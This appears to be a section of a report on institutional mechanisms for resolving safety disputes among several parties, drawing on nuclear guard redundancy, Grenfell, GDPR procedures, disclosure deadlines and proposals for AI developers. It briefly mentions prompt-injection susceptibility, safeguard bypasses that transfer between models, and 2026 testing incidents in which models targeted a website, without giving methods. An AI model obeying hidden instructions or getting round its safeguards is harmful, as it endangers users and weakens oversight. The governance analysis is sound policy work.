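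A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, notes that those who described the curse concede that history does not clearly support a general rule of conformity. The objection is fair when the unilateral act is a disclosure. Daniel Kokotajlo acted alone when he made public the claim about Microsoft's tests in India, and OpenAI's joint safety board would hardly have voted to let him. The curse is a stronger argument against releasing a model unilaterally, because nobody can recall the copies.

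### Whether extra reviewers make each other careless

Changing the number of reviewers may also change the error rates. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US officials hurried to add guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the sites less secure.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* sets out Sagan's three reasons why adding guards can reduce security. Every new guard is another person who might be working for the attackers. Guards may also take less care because they expect a colleague to act, which Sagan calls social shirking. People who feel safer may take greater risks, which he calls overcompensation.

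Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that the result depends on how strong these effects are. In Sagan's example of shirking, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each extra guard. The table gives the chance that at least one guard does the job, if the guards' chances of doing so are otherwise independent.

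| Guards | Sagan's assumption | Bunn's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Neither column rests on measurements. Bunn thought his more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces, and he suggested collecting real figures from mock attacks. He also argued that more guards might help, because guards who think they can win are less likely to run away and a larger force can require two people to be present for critical tasks. Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's three mechanisms and found that infiltration made security worse, shirking made that problem more severe, and overcompensation alone did not backfire. Such a simulation tests whether the reasoning is consistent, but it cannot show how guards behave.

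Moderate shirking by A and D would not cancel the benefit of a veto. A careful reviewer approves 10 percent of unsafe releases. Two lax reviewers who must both agree would let through more than that only if each approved more than about 32 percent. Error rates could rise that far if each reviewer assumed that the other was doing the real checking.

### A named lead

This happened during the refurbishment of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London. A fire there killed 72 people on 14 June 2017, Construction Management reports. The public inquiry found that the architect Studio E, the main contractor Rydon and the cladding subcontractor Harley each assumed another party was responsible for matters affecting fire safety, according to Dezeen. The Construction Index quotes the inquiry's finding that everyone involved in choosing materials for the outside wall thought responsibility for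 the materials' safety "lay with someone else".

Parliament responded with the *Building Safety Act 2022*. In England it covers occupied residential buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. An "accountable person" is anyone who owns the building's common parts, such as the structure, stairs and lifts, or has a legal duty to repair them. If a building has several, the one who owns or must repair the structure and exterior is the principal accountable person. If more than one qualifies, a tribunal chooses.

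*Solomon Unsdorfer v Octagon Overseas Limited & Ors* (Upper Tribunal (Lands Chamber), 2024) explains that having a single principal avoids duplication, confusion and delay. The role is meant to go to whoever is best placed to reduce the danger. Nobody can decline it without giving up the property or the duty to repair it, and a serious breach can lead to two years in prison. These rules address the gap at Grenfell, because a firm can no longer assume that the duty belongs to someone else.

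The same case shows how the method can fail. Canary Riverside, an estate in east London, has five tall buildings whose owners and residents had been in dispute since at least 2005. In 2016 a tribunal put an outside manager in charge of the residential parts. By 2024 the buildings needed major work on their cladding, and the manager had begun preparing for it and applying for public money. But the tribunal held that such a manager cannot be an accountable person, so the new duties fell on the owners, although the work also seemed to be part of the manager's job.

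The owners asked for a ruling in October 2023, but the lower tribunal had still not chosen a principal accountable person when the appeal ended in March 2024. In a note on another case, the law firm CMS points to a further flaw: the section on tribunal rulings gives no right to challenge the registration of the wrong person.

A tribunal can take months to decide who holds the role because the role is a standing one, but the parties to an incident need the answer before the incident starts. Companies A, B, C and E could adopt the Act's method by naming whoever can shut down the service fastest and settling any dispute about the choice when they sign the contract.

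### A binding decision from outside

When a company operates in several European countries, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the lead to the data protection regulator in the country of the company's main EU base. The lead regulator sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead regulator does not accept a reasoned objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national regulators sit.

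Article 65 makes the board's decision binding and prevents a deadlock by lowering the required majority. The board has one month to reach a two-thirds majority, or two in a complex case. If it fails, it has two more weeks to decide by a simple majority, and the chair's vote breaks a tie. The lead regulator must then issue a final decision on that basis within a month.

In December 2018 the Irish regulator began investigating whether WhatsApp had told people clearly enough what it did with their data. Two years later it proposed a fine of between €30 million and €50 million. Eight other regulators objected to its draft, and it referred the dispute to the board in June 2021. The board ruled in July, and in September the Irish regulator fined WhatsApp €225 million. The procedure changed the result, so the other regulators did not have to accept the lead regulator's preference.

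The board took less than two months, but the whole case took almost three years. While the regulators argued, none of them could issue a decision in the case. Having no decision in the meantime is tolerable for a fine over past conduct but would be dangerous for a leak that is still going on. Article 66 of the GDPR partly addresses this by letting a regulator take urgent measures in its own country for up to three months. An agreement between A, B and C could similarly let any of them suspend the service at once and give an outside body a fixed time to decide what happens next.

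An outside decision also has to stay within the limits the parties accepted. In later cases about Meta, which owns WhatsApp, the board told the Irish regulator to investigate further. The regulator argued in court that the board had no power to require this, and lost in January 2025.

### A default with a deadline

Sometimes the parties don't need a judge if they know what will happen on a certain date. Researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell its maker privately first. The maker wants time to fix the flaw and may want to keep it secret indefinitely, while the researcher wants users to know about it. Under a disclosure deadline, the researcher publishes after a fixed period whether or not the maker agrees.

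Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days before publishing a flaw. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between researchers and companies, generally allows 45. With a deadline, the maker gains nothing by failing to answer. The space station partners have no such deadline for their consultations.

A fixed publication date can fall just before a repair is ready. In January 2015 Google's Project Zero published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft was due to release the repair. Microsoft had asked it to wait, and complained that the publication put customers at risk. The next month Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for makers that have a repair scheduled. In 2021 it also began to hold back technical details for 30 days after a timely repair, so that users have time to install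 the repair.

Some flaws take much longer than 90 days to fix. Project Zero reported the processor flaws now known as Spectre and Meltdown in June 2017, but the companies involved kept them secret until January 2018 because chip makers, operating system developers and cloud providers all had to prepare. In that case, the deadline was a starting point for negotiation. Language models raise a harder problem, because a developer may be able to reduce a model's susceptibility to hidden instructions but not remove it. Publishing the flaw after 90 days would then warn deployers but also help attackers, and no complete fix would be available.

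In a dispute about releasing a model, the default matters more than the length of the deadline. If D's silence for ten days counts as approval, A has a reason to send its documents late and in bulk. If silence counts as refusal, D can delay A by doing nothing, and has a reason to do so if A competes with another of D's clients.

### Escalation to the top

Two companies that own a joint venture equally can block each other on every important decision, so their agreement usually has a deadlock clause. Under a typical clause, the venture's managers have a few weeks to settle a dispute before it goes to the chief executives of the two parent companies. If they fail too, an independent expert may decide a technical or financial question. The last step is often a forced sale. In one version, one partner names a price, and the other must either buy that partner's share or sell its own at that price.

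Escalating a dispute to the chief executives helps because they can trade concessions across the organisations' whole relationship, and because managers would usually rather settle than admit to their superiors that they could not. But this freedom to trade is a risk to safety, since a developer's chief executive might drop an objection to a release in return for cheaper computing power. Escalation is also slow, and it fails if the chief executives themselves are the ones in dispute.

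A company can lose its neutral tie-breakers, as the Russian oil company TNK-BP did. BP owned half of it and a group of Russian investors owned the other half. After a bitter dispute in 2008, they added three independent directors to the board. Two of the three resigned at the end of 2011, during another dispute, which left the board with too few members to meet. The partners sold the company to the state oil company Rosneft in 2013.

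An expert is most useful when the parties agree on the question in advance. An expert can answer "does the model pass this test?" more easily than "is the model safe?" The expert panel that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in 2025 had a question to answer but no published test for answering it.

### Rights that a contract leaves open

No contract covers everything, so companies A, B and C may agree on who can change prices and still not foresee a leak. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, distinguishes specific rights, which a contract assigns, from residual rights of control, which are the rights to decide everything the contract leaves open. In their theory, owning an asset means holding the residual rights over it.

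These rights affect how much effort each side makes beforehand. Suppose C could spend $1 million on better monitoring that would make the assistant worth $1.5 million more. If C needs A's consent to use the monitoring, it has to bargain with A over the gain. An equal split would give C $750,000, which is less than the monitoring costs, so C does not invest. If C holds the residual rights, it can keep the full gain, so the investment is worthwhile. But A then has less reason to make efforts that the contract doesn't specify, such as studying how the model behaves in C's product. Grossman and Hart conclude that the rights should go to the side whose investment matters more.

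By this reasoning, C should hold the residual rights over an assistant if the assistant's safety depends mostly on monitoring customers and data, and A should hold them if it depends mostly on understanding the model. B has the residual rights over the servers because it owns them, but it may be the wrong organisation to make a decision about the assistant.

The theory assumes that the parties can bargain their way to the best available outcome after something unexpected happens, but there is no time to bargain during a leak. It also counts only the gains and losses of the parties to the contract, which leaves out the customers whose data leaks. A contract should therefore expressly assign the right to suspend a service, and rely on residual rights only for matters that can wait.

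### Formal and real authority

Whoever receives the right to decide may still depend on someone else's knowledge. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a principal holds the right to decide, and an agent can investigate the options and recommend one. If the principal does not know enough to judge, it accepts the agent's recommendation, provided that their interests are similar enough. If neither knows enough, the principal does nothing, because an unknown option might be disastrous.

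Suppose the principal finds out what it needs to know in 30 percent of cases and the agent in 80 percent, independently. The principal makes an informed decision 30 percent of the time. In 56 percent of cases (0.7 × 0.8), only the agent knows enough, so its recommendation decides the matter and it has real authority without a formal right to decide. In the remaining 14 percent, neither knows enough to act.

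The principal could investigate more, but the agent may then try less hard because it expects to be overruled. If the principal's chance of knowing enough rises to 60 percent and the agent's falls to 40 percent, the share of cases in which neither knows enough increases from 14 percent to 24 percent. Giving the agent formal authority encourages it to investigate, but it will then make some decisions that the principal would not have wanted.

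In the dispute over the leaking module, NASA was in the principal's position and Roscosmos in the agent's. Likewise, even if one of the evaluators working inside OpenAI had a veto over releases, OpenAI would have most of the real authority as long as it chose what the evaluator could see.

### Proposals for AI

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a tie-breaking rule for competing AI developers. Each would test its most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain research and tell the others, which would pause related work. They would resume after analysing the danger and meeting agreed safety thresholds.

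Alaga and Schuett described four ways for developers to coordinate a pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with each other to pause, or hire the same auditor and promise to pause when it found a danger. A law could also require them to test and pause. They also discuss practical and legal obstacles, including competition law, since rivals that agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel.

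The scheme lets one developer's failed test stop several companies, so the risk of a false alarm rises with the number of developers. If each of four developers had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one would be 19 percent. Developers might also avoid running tests that could halt their own work. A common auditor would reduce that temptation, but an error in its tests would affect every developer at once, as the faulty setup at Irregular did.

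Developers have adopted parts of the idea without the joint pause. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each would set for itself. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Neither commitment requires one company to stop because another has found a danger. Anthropic acted alone when it stopped its cyber tests in July 2026.

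*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI systems, legal protection for researchers who look for them in good faith, and a shared centre that would pass each report to every organisation it might affect. A method of bypassing the safeguards on one company's model often works on another's, so telling only the first developer leaves the rest exposed.

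Software security already has bodies that do this, including the CERT Coordination Center. For AI, the central part of the proposal does not seem to have been carried out yet. In the 2026 testing incidents, a shared centre could have sent one notice to all four developers, and perhaps to the owner of the website that several of their models had targeted. It could not have ordered any of them to stop testing, but each would have known in July that it had a decision to make.
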